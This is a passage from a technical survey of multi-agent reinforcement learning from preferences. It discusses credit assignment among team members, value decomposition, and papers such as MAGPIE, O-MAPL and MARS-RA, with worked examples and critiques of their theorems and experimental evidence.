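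Shani and colleagues found something similar with a simulated car dealer who tries to get a high price. They generated the comparisons from the sale prices using the Bradley-Terry formula, so no preferences were circular. Their game-based algorithm still earned 58.6, compared with 53.2 for an agent trained on a learned reward and 58.4 for one that received the true price as its reward. Circular preferences therefore cannot explain the advantage over the learned reward, which may have come from how well the two learned models generalized to new conversations.

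Maximising the win rate ignores how much better the winner is. Munos and colleagues note that it can disagree with maximising reward even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose a robot can take a safe action that always leads to a run with a score of 1, or a gamble that leads to a score of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected score, 3 rather than 1. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a teacher prefers the gamble's run only 49% of the time, so maximising the win rate selects the safe action. That is the better choice if the scores are an artefact of the fitting. But if they measure something real, such as parcels delivered, the robot gives up two-thirds of the expected deliveries to win slightly more comparisons.

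## Teams with a shared goal: what the teacher should compare

In a team, several agents act in the same clip and pursue one goal. When a teacher prefers a clip, the learning algorithm has to work out which agents and which steps were responsible for the result. A 50-step clip of five agents contains 250 actions, but the teacher's answer is a single bit.

### One answer for two agents

*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which two agents start behind a locked door. The door opens once the agents have triggered two switches, and at least one of them must then reach a target on the other side. The quickest solution is for each agent to take one switch.

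Suppose a teacher compares two clips of this task. In the first, the orange agent triggers a switch while the green agent stands in a corner. In the second, the orange agent wanders about and the green agent walks towards the other switch without reaching it. The teacher prefers the first clip because it is the only one in which the team triggers a switch. A reward model for the whole team then gives that clip a higher reward. If both agents train on this reward, the green agent receives as much for standing in the corner as the orange agent receives for triggering the switch.

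Giving each agent its own reward does not solve the problem. If a clip's score is the sum of the two agents' rewards and all rewards start at 0, the Bradley-Terry probability is 0.5, and the loss has a slope of magnitude 0.5 with respect to every reward. With a learning rate of 0.2, one training step adds 0.1 to the rewards for triggering the switch and standing in the corner. It also subtracts 0.1 from the rewards for wandering and walking to the second switch, so the green agent now has a reason to stay in the corner.

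More comparisons can correct this if they vary enough. If the green agent had stood in the corner in both clips, its reward would have cancelled out and the comparison would have changed only the orange agent's reward. But if the green agent is idle in every clip where the orange agent succeeds, no number of answers will separate the effect of its idleness from that of the orange agent's success. The robot arm example had the same gap in coverage, since the faster run was always the steadier one too.

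Contributions can also cancel out. Lin and colleagues describe a moment when one agent helps the team and the other hinders it. If their contributions are +1 and −1, the total is 0, the same as for two idle agents. A teacher comparing these totals can only guess or call a tie, even though each agent's contribution warrants a clear judgment.

With a shared reward, an agent that keeps trying different actions will eventually learn which ones raise the team's total, but this can take a long time, and the agent may learn to do nothing first. In the switch task, a hand-written team reward gives both agents 1 point per switch. If the orange agent learns to trigger both switches, the green agent collects 2 points for doing nothing. The algorithms below are designed to identify each agent's contribution earlier, some by changing the reward model and others by changing the question the teacher answers.

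### Dividing the credit inside the reward model

The teacher's task stays the same if the question is still about whole-team clips and the reward model does the dividing. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Global Preferences*, take this approach with the multi-agent preference transformer (MAPT), a cascade of transformers that models how steps depend on one another and how agents do. The single-agent *Preference Transformer* scored a clip by a weighted sum of its steps' rewards. The natural extension to a team has one term for every agent at every step,

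$$\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t\sum_i w_t^i\,\hat r_t^i,$$

where the weight $w_t^i$ can depend on the whole clip, including what the other agents were doing.

If the network gave the orange agent a weight of 0.9 and the green agent 0.1, the training step above would add 0.09 to the reward for triggering the switch and 0.01 to the reward for standing in the corner. However, the network has to learn these weights from the same answers it uses to learn the rewards. It can use patterns across many clips that are lost in a plain sum, but it cannot separate the contributions of two agents whose behaviour always varied together.

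Zhu and colleagues report large improvements on cooperative tasks and say that the learned rewards closely resemble those experts had written. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains a team reward and individual rewards together through value decomposition, which expresses the team's value as a combination of the agents' individual values.

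### Comparing the agents with one another

In *DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024), the teacher still compares trajectories but also judges which agent contributed more. The two kinds of answer complement each other. Suppose comparisons between clips suggest that the two agents' rewards in the first clip add up to 2. The rewards could then be 1 and 1, or 2 and 0. If comparisons between the agents also suggest that the orange agent's reward is 2 higher than the green agent's, only 2 for orange and 0 for green fits both.

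Comparisons between agents would not be enough on their own, because they cannot distinguish two idle agents from two hard-working ones. Each pair is tied, and adding the same amount to both agents' rewards does not change the result of the comparison. Kang and colleagues collected their labels from a language model and report significant gains over other methods in a set of StarCraft battles where the ordinary reward is sparse.

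Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MARS-RA*, ask only about agents, and leave the question of whether the team is succeeding to the task's own reward. Their robots see the world through cameras, and their teacher is a multimodal model, a language model that also reads images. Each round of credit assignment has three steps:

1. The multimodal model looks at two robots' camera images and judges which robot is contributing more to the team, or calls a tie. It judges each pair twice, with the images in both orders, because such models can favour whichever comes first.
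2. A Bradley-Terry model turns the answers into one score per robot, and a softmax function turns the scores into shares $\psi^i$ that add up to 1. If two robots' scores differ by 1, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27.
3. Each robot receives the task's reward plus a multiple of $\gamma\psi^i_{t+1}-\psi^i_t$, the discounted change in its share.

The third step uses *potential-based shaping*, an older technique for adding hints to a reward without changing the task. The share at the end of an episode counts as 0, so the discounted bonuses along a run add up to $-\psi^i_0$, whatever the robot does in between. Bad rankings can therefore slow learning, but in theory cannot change which policies are best. This protection depends on having a correct reward for the task, and preference-based learning is usually meant to work without one.

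The shares are also purely relative, so they don't change if both robots improve equally. If only one improves, the other's share falls even if it performs as well as before.

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated tasks: two robots passing through a doorway, three herding sheep and four collecting balls. Robots dropped out when their batteries ran down and rejoined later. Pairwise questions easily accommodate these changes because they don't depend on the size of the team. The algorithm succeeded in about 70% of attempts at herding and roughly half of attempts at the other two tasks, while every other algorithm tested stayed below 50% on all three. With two real robots at a doorway, it succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts.

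The multimodal models were far from perfect judges. Measured against a detailed reward that the researchers had written for the benchmark, the two best were right more than 70% of the time. They made the most mistakes when all the robots were facing a wall. When three agents are compared in pairs, random answers would produce a circular ranking 25% of the time (two of the eight possible outcomes). The actual rate was 8.95%, so the models' answers usually gave a single ranking.

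Repeating a question removes only some of these errors. Wang and colleagues prove that with more comparisons, the scores approach the multimodal model's underlying ratings of the robots. If that model always credits the robot nearest to the sheep, more comparisons will only repeat that mistake. The paper also shows that the scores match Shapley values, which measure an agent's average contribution across all possible smaller teams, but this result assumes that the multimodal model's judgments already follow Shapley values.

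In an ablation, the same multimodal model gave each robot a score between 0 and 1 instead of comparing pairs. Performance then fluctuated during training and ended lower on the three robot tasks, although scores worked about as well as comparisons in a cooking game with clearer goals. Comparisons may have done better partly because they involve asking the model more questions. Four robots require 12 ordered comparisons, whereas a single query can score them all, and averaging 12 answers reduces noise whether they are scores or comparisons.

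### Good boats and poor boats

A person watching five agents would have to make ten comparisons to cover every pair. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the teacher mark each agent instead. In its simulation, five unmanned boats defend an island against five faster attackers. The teacher watches an episode and marks each defending boat as good or poor, and the algorithm treats every good boat as preferred to every poor one. Three good boats and two poor ones thus yield six comparisons from five marks. If the teacher marks all five boats as poor, the loss contains no comparisons and the algorithm learns nothing from the episode, even though it may have been the most instructive one.

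The boats already had a policy, trained on an ordinary reward for defending the island. The feedback was meant to add habits that this reward did not cover. Kim and colleagues sort such feedback into three levels: a single boat's conduct, its interactions with other boats, and the team's strategy towards the attackers. The levels help the teacher organise observations but do not change how the boats learn. The researchers tested one rule at each level.

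| Rule | Accuracy of reward model, team-level feedback | Accuracy of reward model, agent-level feedback | Island defended, before and after | Rule followed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside a circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 85.3%, 84.7% | 67.7%, 72.4% |
| Do not cross another boat's path | 80.6% | 99.3% | 85.3%, 89.5% | 38.6%, 45.0% |
| One defender per attacker | 84.0% | 94.7% | 85.3%, 88.7% | 51.6%, 59.9% |

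Marking individual boats made a large difference for the two rules that involve several boats, but none for the circle, the simplest of the three. Even when the researchers made 10% of the labels wrong, the agent-level model for crossing paths was right 95.0% of the time, well above the team-level model with clean labels. But it is unclear whether the two models had to predict the same labels. If each predicted its own kind of feedback, the team-level labels may have been harder to predict.

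Kim and colleagues left team-level feedback out of the policy experiments because the reward models trained on it had done poorly. The last two columns therefore show that agent-level feedback improves behaviour, but not that it does so more than team-level feedback would. The improvement is also small for such accurate reward models. The model for crossing paths was right 99.3% of the time, yet the trained boats followed the rule only 45% of the time. One possible reason is that each boat receives the learned reward all at once at the end of the episode. The feedback identifies which boat was at fault, but reinforcement learning still has to work out when in the episode the fault occurred.

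The boats also kept their original reward. They still defended the island successfully when the learned reward had a weight of 5 or less, but never did when the weight was 25 or more. In the task of matching defenders to attackers, a very high weight even made them follow the rule less often. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the positive correlation between following the rule and succeeding at the task, but over-optimisation could also explain it.

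### Judging one agent at a time

Instead of comparing agents, Lin and colleagues use a language model to label whether the scene, described from one agent's point of view, is better for the team before or after that agent's action. If the orange agent steps towards a switch while the green agent steps away from one, the orange agent's label favours the later situation and the green agent's label favours the earlier one, so the two judgements no longer cancel.

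The language model is also prompted to assume that the teammate will act as well as possible. Without this assumption, each agent's best choice of switch depends on where the other seems to be heading, and two undecided agents can wait for each other indefinitely. The assumption also prevents the labels from rewarding an agent for doing a lazy teammate's work.

From these labels, the algorithm learns a score for every situation and rewards each agent with the change in its score. If an agent and its teammates all return to where they started, the agent's total reward is zero, which prevents the circular driving that was a problem with learned advantages. If the language model's labels for two situations contradict each other, the scores end up close together and the reward is near zero. The one exception to the formula is that an agent that stands still gets exactly 0, even if a teammate's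 movement has changed its score. In principle, an agent could exploit this by moving when a teammate is about to raise its score and standing still when a teammate is about to lower it.

In the switch task, agents trained with GPT-4o's labels reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps, faster than with ordinary team rewards or simple individual ones. Rewards from the smallest language model failed, and those from a medium-sized model beat the ordinary rewards only when the model labelled every pair twice. In a test with artificial errors, four rounds of labels that were 80% correct were enough to reach the best return. Each result is an average of only three runs. Standard value-decomposition methods made little progress in the first 250,000 steps but learned much faster a few hundred thousand steps later, so the main gain was speed.

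Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, give every agent its own teacher. They argue that nobody can reliably judge attackers, defenders and supporters all at once, whereas a specialist could follow one of them. Their algorithm, MAGPIE, repeats four steps:

1. The agents play, and a replay buffer stores their experience.
2. Each agent's teacher compares 300 pairs of clips, judging only how well that agent played its part.
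3. Each agent's reward model trains on its own teacher's answers. The team's reward is the sum of all the learned rewards.
4. The algorithm recalculates the stored rewards, as PEBBLE does, and trains the team on them with QMIX, a standard value-decomposition method.

Mu and colleagues compared MAGPIE with QMIX trained on the true reward. In one task, only the speaker knows the target and only the listener can move. In another, three agents have to cover three landmarks. The researchers also built a model of a phone factory in which three agents set the speeds of successive stages. MAGPIE performed nearly as well as QMIX on every task. It was slightly slower and slightly worse on the landmark task, where it also performed comparably to QMIX in teams of up to six.

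The teachers were scripts, with most of the credit assignment already built into their rules. In the factory, the first stage's teacher gave points for that stage's own efficiency and the output of the whole line, and subtracted points if parts piled up at the next stage. Writing this rule required knowing how one agent's choices affect the others. The experiments show that comparisons can pass such knowledge on to a team, but not that a person assigned to one agent would have it.

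MAGPIE also beat MAPT and a plain reward model for the whole team, but the test put both at a disadvantage. Whenever the individual teachers disagreed about a pair, these methods received a random label, which was meant to imitate an overwhelmed human judge. If the preferences of three agents were unrelated, the teachers would disagree on three-quarters of all pairs. They should agree more often in a cooperative task, but the random labels could still make both methods perform much worse. The scripts calculated a numerical score for each agent, so adding the scores would have produced a sensible team label for every pair. Without a comparison that uses those labels, it is hard to tell how much of MAGPIE's lead comes from separate teachers and how much from the random labels.

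### What the equilibrium theorems guarantee

Mu and colleagues prove that agent-specific preferences lead to a Nash equilibrium. In their first theorem, an idealised procedure changes one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed. It keeps a change if that agent's teacher prefers the result and stops when no teacher prefers any further change. The stopping point is an equilibrium by definition, so the proof mainly has to show that the procedure stops.

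If the teachers' preferences conflict, the robots might never settle on a choice. Suppose two robots, A and B, can each take a left or a right gap. A's teacher wants them to use the same gap, and B's teacher wants them to use different ones. If both start on the left, B moves right, A follows, B moves back to the left, and A follows again, so both are back on the left.

The paper's fourth assumption rules out such cycles. It requires each teacher to prefer a change in its agent's policy exactly when the change raises the whole team's expected return. Every accepted change then increases that return, so a series of accepted changes cannot lead back to the policies it started from. But to satisfy this assumption, a teacher has to foresee how one agent's behaviour affects the whole team's results, and separate teachers were supposed to make that unnecessary.

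Even when the procedure stops, the result can be poor. Suppose the two robots are carrying a tray and earn 10 if both go left, 1 if both go right and 0 if they separate. If both are going right, either robot switching alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. "Both right" is therefore an equilibrium with a Nash gap of zero. If the procedure starts there, it stays there, because reaching 10 would require both robots to switch at once.

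The second theorem is closer to the algorithm that Mu and colleagues use. It states that any joint policy that maximises the sum of the learned rewards is an equilibrium for the true team reward. When all agents share one reward, a policy that maximises it is always an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the reward above its maximum by changing its own behaviour. The theorem adds the step from the learned reward to the true one. This step relies on the assumption about teachers and on a second assumption, that whatever an agent gains from a preferred change exceeds any loss to the other agents. MAGPIE encourages the second condition with a small penalty that applies when an agent's preferred clip has the lower predicted team total. The penalty makes the learned total agree with the teacher, which helps only if the teacher was right. Removing it made little difference to the results.

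Maximising the true reward would produce 10, but maximising the sum of the learned rewards may not, because separately learned rewards may lack a common scale, as with the two robots on the desk. In the table, the team's true reward is the sum of the two robots' parts, but A's learned reward is 20 times too large.

| | A's part | B's part | True total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go left | 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 | 11.9 |
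| Both go right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 18.1 |
| They separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner sends both robots right, and the team earns 1 instead of 10. Each teacher still correctly ranks every change by a single robot, as long as the robots do not randomise, and the result is still an equilibrium. The theorem holds, but it does not rule out losing this much reward.

A factor of 20 is extreme, but a smaller error would be enough if the two outcomes were closer in value. A later theorem about finite data allows learned rewards to differ from the true ones in scale, but it uses the same scale for every agent. When the teachers are scripts that never err, their answers do not determine the scale, which then depends on details of training. Those details were the same for every agent in the experiments, which may be why the simple sum worked so well there.

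That theorem also bounds how much one agent could still gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The bound is $2n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for $n$ agents whose learned rewards are each wrong by at most $\epsilon$ per step. With three agents, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 6, which is 600 times the error in a single reward.

### Agents with different jobs

Mu and colleagues criticise methods that compare agents for assuming that the agents have similar roles. They argue that if one robot guards a door while another explores, asking which did better is meaningless or misleading. The tests of these methods provide little evidence against this criticism. In the study by Kim and colleagues, for example, all the defending boats had the same speed and job, so it was reasonable to mark some as better than others.

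The criticism does not apply to Lin and colleagues, who compare two situations of the same agent. They use one reward model for interchangeable agents but separate ones for agents with different jobs. They tested this in a rescue task where one agent can only heal victims and the other only clear rubble. With labels from GPT-4o, the pair learned to clear the blocked passage first while treating the accessible victim. Their 2025 method therefore already judged unlike agents separately, though it used one language model instead of several specialists.

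In MARS-RA, the teacher judges which robot contributed more to the team, not which performed its own job better. This comparison makes sense even between a guard and an explorer, though it may be hard to make. A football coach can judge whether the goalkeeper or the striker did more to win a match, but probably less reliably than whether the goalkeeper played better this week than last.

MAGPIE also has to compare unlike agents, because it adds the guard's learned reward to the explorer's. The sum determines how much gain for one agent makup for a loss to the other, and no teacher has judged whether that balance is right. The agent comparisons in *DPM* provide some of this information, though roughly, and a few comparisons of whole-team clips would also help. In the tray example, a single judgement that going left together is better than going right together would contradict the learned totals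 of 11.9 for left and 18.1 for right.

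## Training teams directly from comparisons

MAGPIE learns a reward for each agent and then trains the team on the sum of these rewards. A single agent can be trained without a reward model. Inverse preference learning fits a Q-function to the comparisons, and contrastive preference learning fits the policy directly. This is harder with a team because there can be too many joint actions to learn a separate value for each. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 possible combinations at every step. After training, each agent also usually has to act without knowing what the others see.

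### One value for the team, one for each agent

Most algorithms for cooperative teams use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the learning algorithm can use everything the agents observe and do. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. Robots can therefore learn in a simulator that records everything and later work in a building with poor radio reception.

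Value decomposition links these two stages by building the team's Q-value out of one value per agent. In a linear version for two agents,

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=w_1\,q_1(o_1,a_1)+w_2\,q_2(o_2,a_2)+b,$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes. Take the task with the two switches. Suppose the orange agent's value is 3 for triggering its switch and 1 for wandering, and the green agent's value is 2 for walking to the other switch and 0 for standing in the corner. With weights of 1 and 2 and $b=0$, the team's values are:

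| | Green walks to its switch | Green stands in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| **Orange triggers its switch** | 7 | 3 |
| **Orange wanders** | 5 | 1 |

If no weight is negative, each agent can take the action with its own highest value, and the team gets the highest total. With five agents and ten actions each, this means comparing 50 values per step instead of 100,000. The oldest methods fix every weight at 1, while QMIX, which MAGPIE uses, learns how to combine the values with a small neural network.

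However, a plain sum doesn't suit every team. When the two robots on the desk share their total reward, they earn 3 if exactly one of them goes through the gap, 0 if both wait and −6 if both go. The least-squares fit of a sum to these four outcomes gives each robot −1.5 for going and 1.5 for waiting. Both robots then wait and earn nothing, because a sum of separate values cannot represent how the value of going depends on what the other robot does.

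### O-MAPL: a team's values from comparisons

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, combine value decomposition with inverse preference learning. Their algorithm learns offline from pairs of whole-team clips with a single label per pair. Each agent has a network for its Q-value $q_i$, another for its state value $v_i$ and a third for its policy. A linear mixer combines the $q_i$ into $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and the $v_i$ into $V_{\text{tot}}$. The algorithm repeats three updates:

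1. It adjusts the $q_i$ and the mixing weights until the rewards they imply, $Q_{\text{tot}}(o,a)-\gamma V_{\text{tot}}(o')$, explain the teacher's choices under the Bradley-Terry model. Here $o'$ is what the team observes next. An extra term pulls the implied rewards towards 1, much like the penalty in the single-agent method.
2. It adjusts the $v_i$ so that $V_{\text{tot}}$ matches $Q_{\text{tot}}$.
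3. Each agent imitates its own actions in the data, giving more weight to the steps at which the team did well.

The second update is necessary because the value of a state should be a soft maximum over all joint actions,

$$V_{\text{tot}}=\beta\log\sum_a\mu(a)\,e^{Q_{\text{tot}}(a)/\beta},$$

where $\mu(a)$ is how often the recorded teams chose joint action $a$ in that state, and $\beta$ sets how closely the new policy must stay to theirs. Nobody can add up 100,000 terms at every step, so Bui and colleagues minimise a loss that needs only recorded actions:

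$$\mathbb E\left[e^{(Q_{\text{tot}}-V_{\text{tot}})/\beta}-\frac{Q_{\text{tot}}-V_{\text{tot}}}{\beta}-1\right].$$

Suppose $\beta=1$ and the data contain two joint actions equally often, with Q-values of 1 and 0. The loss is lowest at the soft maximum, $V_{\text{tot}}=\ln((e+1)/2)\approx 0.62$.

The imitation step weights each recorded joint action by $e^{(Q_{\text{tot}}-V_{\text{tot}})/\beta}$. In the example, the better action gets a weight of 1.46 and the worse one 0.54, so the agents learn to choose the better one 73% of the time. All agents get the same weight at each step, so the green agent can still get credit for idling when the orange agent succeeds.

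### Why the mixer is linear

The logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability is a concave function of the difference between two clips' scores, so it has no false peaks where training could get stuck. With a linear mixer, that difference is linear in every agent's Q-values, so the objective stays concave in them. Bui and colleagues prove this, and also that the loss for $V$ is convex in the $v_i$.

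A two-layer mixer loses this concavity because it applies a nonlinear function to its inputs. Suppose such a mixer passes one agent's value $q$ through $\max(0,q)$, and the result is the difference between the two clips' scores. The log-probability of the teacher's choice is then −0.693 at $q=-2$, −0.693 at $q=0$, and −0.127 at $q=2$. The value at the midpoint is below the average of the two ends, −0.41, which is impossible for a concave function. The curve is also flat for negative $q$, so training that starts there never improves $q$. Bui and colleagues also favor a linear mixer for a practical reason, which is that earlier work found that two-layer mixers overfit small offline datasets.

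The guarantee is limited because the objective is concave in the agents' values when the weights are fixed, and in the weights when the values are fixed, but not in both together. Doubling an agent's weight and halving its values leaves the team's value unchanged, so there is no single best solution. The proof also assumes that training can set each value freely. In practice, the values come from neural networks, for which no such guarantee exists.

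### When separate policies agree with the team's

The agents act separately after training, so their policies need to work together. Bui and colleagues prove that if each agent solves its own imitation problem, the resulting policies together solve the team's imitation problem. The theorem considers only team policies in which the agents choose their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' probabilities. The logarithm of this product is a sum, so the team's problem splits into one problem per agent.

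This does not guarantee good teamwork. Suppose the recorded robots went through the gap in either order equally often, and $Q_{\text{tot}}$ correctly assigns both orders much higher values than colliding or both waiting. (The practical version of O-MAPL can represent these values because its mixing weights for $Q$ depend on the joint action.) Each robot then learns by imitation to go half the time. They collide in a quarter of their attempts and both wait in another quarter, so their average reward is 0. They could earn 3 every time with a different pair of independent policies, in which A always goes and B always waits. The theorem still holds because the robots have imitated the good examples as closely as independent agents can.

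### How much O-MAPL gains

The main tests were 19 battles from the computer game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit. The dataset for each battle held 2,000 compared pairs of clips. One set of labels came from a rule that ranked clips by the quality of their source dataset, for example "expert" over "medium". GPT-4o produced the other set from descriptions of the units' health, positions and so on. The table gives some of the win rates with the rule-based labels. The figures come from the January 2025 preprint of the paper, which Bui and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. The two-stage method learns a reward model and then trains the team on it. The version with fixed weights is O-MAPL with every mixing weight set to 1.

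| Task | Imitating preferred clips | Independent learners | Two-stage | Fixed weights | O-MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 89.3% | 89.8% | 49.0% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 38.7% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 47.9% | 53.7% |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 23.8% | 21.1% | 23.2% | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| Zerg, 20 against 20 | 19.9% | 11.1% | 5.7% | 22.5% | 24.8% |
| Average of all 19 | 25.8% | 22.8% | 24.4% | 32.5% | 35.1% |

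The reported spread around most of these win rates is about 20 percentage points, which is larger than nearly all the differences. Averaging many batches of about four battles would produce roughly that spread, so it may reflect luck in single battles more than differences between training runs. Still, O-MAPL beat the version with fixed weights on 16 of the 19 tasks, tied on one and lost on two. Learning the weights probably helps, but by only 2 or 3 points on average.

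Most of the advantage therefore comes from what the two versions share, which is learning one value for the team and imitating good steps. The independent learners, which each applied the single-agent method separately, did slightly worse on average than imitating the preferred clips. So did the two-stage method, which is a poor result for reward models, although a different offline algorithm might have made better use of the same learned reward.

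Bui and colleagues also tested the methods on three simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents, with 1,000 pairs per task. O-MAPL clearly led only on the one-legged Hopper, with a return of 1,114 against 890 for the two-stage method. On the half-cheetah, O-MAPL scored 4,382 with a spread of 190, and the version with fixed weights scored 4,288 with a spread of 273.

With GPT-4o's labels, O-MAPL did better on 18 of the 19 battles, and its average rose to 38.5%. This is plausible because the rule labels a clip from an expert team as better even if the team played badly in it. None of these tests used labels from people.

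### When the team learns only the final result

Imitation can only recombine what is already in the data. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by the same three researchers, replaces it with ordinary reinforcement learning for teams that can keep practising. The team receives a reward only at the end of each episode. The paper's algorithm, IMAP, compares pairs of episodes by preferring the one with the higher final reward, or by having Qwen-4B, a small language model, judge summaries of both. It then learns $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and $V_{\text{tot}}$ much as O-MAPL does.

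These values imply a reward for the team at every step and one for each agent, $q_i-\gamma v_i'$, where $v_i'$ is the agent's value at the next step. Suppose the mixing weights are 1 and 2, and the implied rewards are 1 for the orange agent and −0.5 for the green one. The weighted contributions cancel, so the team reward is 0 and would give neither agent anything to learn from. IMAP instead uses PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, to train each policy on the agent's own implied reward plus the change in the team's value. But the labels constrain only the team's total, so the division between agents is only as accurate as the linear decomposition.

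| Method | Protoss, 5 against 5 | Terran, 5 against 5 | Half-cheetah (return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the final reward | 0% | 32.0% | 1,824 |
| Learned team values, then imitation | 15.0% | 32.5% | 1,778 |
| PPO on step rewards fitted to the final reward | 27.0% | 38.1% | 2,479 |
| IMAP, comparing final rewards | 44.0% | 46.8% | 3,854 |
| IMAP, comparisons by Qwen-4B | 48.3% | 55.5% | – |

The win rates are averages of five runs with spreads of about 3 to 6 points, so this evidence is stronger than O-MAPL's. The method in the second row closely resembles O-MAPL, but it did worse than a plain regression on the final reward. The recipe works much better with a dataset that already contains expert play, probably because an untrained team produces few good episodes to imitate.

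The researchers' own ablation gives limited support to their claim that separate signals for each agent are crucial. In battles of ten against ten, separate signals raised the win rate from 36.2% to 38.2% for Terran and from 26.2% to 27.8% for Zerg, but both gains are smaller than the spread between runs.

### A label for each agent

O-MAPL and IMAP both have to infer from team labels which agent deserves the credit. In *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) have the teacher compare the two clips as a whole and also judge, for each agent, in which clip it did better. For a team of five, this adds five labels per pair of clips. Ranking the agents against one another at every step, as *DPM* does, would take 1,000 labels for two 50-step clips.

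Their algorithm, AMADPO, first trains a predictor on 500 labelled pairs. The predictor then labels 3,000 further pairs and gives each agent in each clip a weight $\omega_i$, which is higher the better the agent seems to have played. The policies train on these pairs with a form of direct preference optimisation, in which the score of a clip of $T$ steps is

$$\frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_i\omega_i\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_i(a_t^i\mid o_t^i)}{\mu_i(a_t^i\mid o_t^i)}.$$

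AMADPO obtains the reference policy $\mu_i$ by imitating the dataset. It uses no Q-function or reinforcement learning, but its predictor is in effect a reward model, used only for labelling and weighting.

Training lowers the score of the rejected clip, so the weights would penalize the better agent most. If the predictor scores two agents in that clip at 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. AMADPO therefore reverses the weights in rejected clips, giving the better agent 0.27. Kou and colleagues describe this as learning from good agents in both clips. That overstates it, because the loss still makes the good agent's actions in the rejected clip less probable, though by less than it would without the reversal.

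To test the method, they built datasets for 12 StarCraft maps in which skilled and unskilled agents played on the same team. AMADPO earned a higher return than a multi-agent version of contrastive preference learning on 21 of the 24 datasets. It also beat ICQ, an offline algorithm trained on the true reward, on 19 datasets. On the "corridor" map with the better data, AMADPO's return was 13.7, compared with 10.4 for ICQ and 7.8 for contrastive preference learning.

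Much of this advantage probably comes from the extra labels. A script assigned them according to which policy had controlled each agent, so they directly identified the skilled agents. ICQ had no such information. The methods that learned a reward model also received the agents' labels and still did badly, which is better evidence for the direct approach. The evidence for reversing the weights is less reliable. On one map, the return fell from 9.46 to 6.82 without the reversal, but the paper reports the same 6.82, with the same spread, for an unrelated ablation. At least one of the two figures is probably a mistake.

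### Language models that work together

Researchers have also begun to apply multi-agent reinforcement learning to language models that collaborate. Suppose one model writes a plan, another turns it into a program, and a judge compares two finished programs. Direct preference optimisation can treat the plan and the program as one long answer, because their log-probabilities add. But if the judge rejects a program because of a bug, training also makes its plan less probable, even if the plan was good.

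Comparing two programs written from the same plan would show which was better programmed. It would also meet the method's condition that both answers respond to the same input, because the plan is part of the second model's input. In one respect, such a team has an easier task than the robots at the gap. The two models don't have to guess each other's choices, because the second reads what the first has written before it acts.

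### Agents that see only their neighbours

All the methods so far train the team in one place. In a large network, such as the traffic lights of a city, it may be impractical to collect everything centrally, and no teacher could watch it all. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let each agent learn from comparisons of its own neighbourhood. Their algorithm has no reward model, no Q-function and no central learner. Each round works as follows:

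1. Every agent draws a random vector $v_i$ and considers changing its policy parameters by $\mu v_i$, where $\mu$ is a small number.
2. The team plays a number of episodes with the current parameters and the same number with the changed ones.
3. For each pair of episodes, a panel of teachers compares two clips that show only the agent and its neighbours up to $\kappa$ links away.
4. The agent converts the share of votes into a difference in score, as in SP3O, averages over the pairs, and moves its parameters along $v_i$ in proportion.

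If 550 of 1,000 votes favour the changed policies in every pair, the difference is $\ln(0.55/0.45)=0.2$. With $\mu=0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the agent adds $0.2v_i$ to its parameters. If only 450 votes favoured the change, it would subtract the same amount. The neighbours' policy changes in the same round also affect the votes, but this effect averages out over many rounds because all the agents draw their vectors independently. An agent therefore doesn't need a model of each agent's contribution, but without one its signal is noisier.

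Dai and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets as close as desired to a point where the gradient of the team's return is zero, given enough rounds, episodes and votes, large enough neighbourhoods and long enough clips. The policy at that point may not be the best one. In the tray example, two robots that both go right could keep doing so indefinitely. The proof also assumes that the teachers' errors follow a known formula and that the agents keep trying every joint action in every state.

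The theorem is of little use for choosing the neighbourhood size. The error from ignoring distant agents shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{\kappa+1}$, so with $\gamma=0.9$, a neighbourhood would have to extend 21 links to bring this factor below 0.1. The experiments suggest that much smaller neighbourhoods are enough. In one, four agents in a chain had to reach a common goal on a 5-by-5 grid. The team came close to the best possible return even though each agent's clips showed only its immediate neighbours. It did better than a centralised form of DPO and a distributed algorithm that received the true rewards. The same ranking held for 20 predators hunting 10 prey on an 8-by-8 grid, where larger neighbourhoods improved the result further.

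These simulations required many answers from teachers. On the small grid, each of the four agents showed 500 pairs of clips to 1,000 teachers, so a single policy update took 2 million answers. The predators needed 400,000 answers per update. Dai and colleagues point out that a trained preference model could supply the answers, and at this scale one would be necessary. Adding agents to the network doesn't make each question larger, because a teacher never has to watch more than one neighbourhood.

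## Agents with different interests: finding an equilibrium from comparisons

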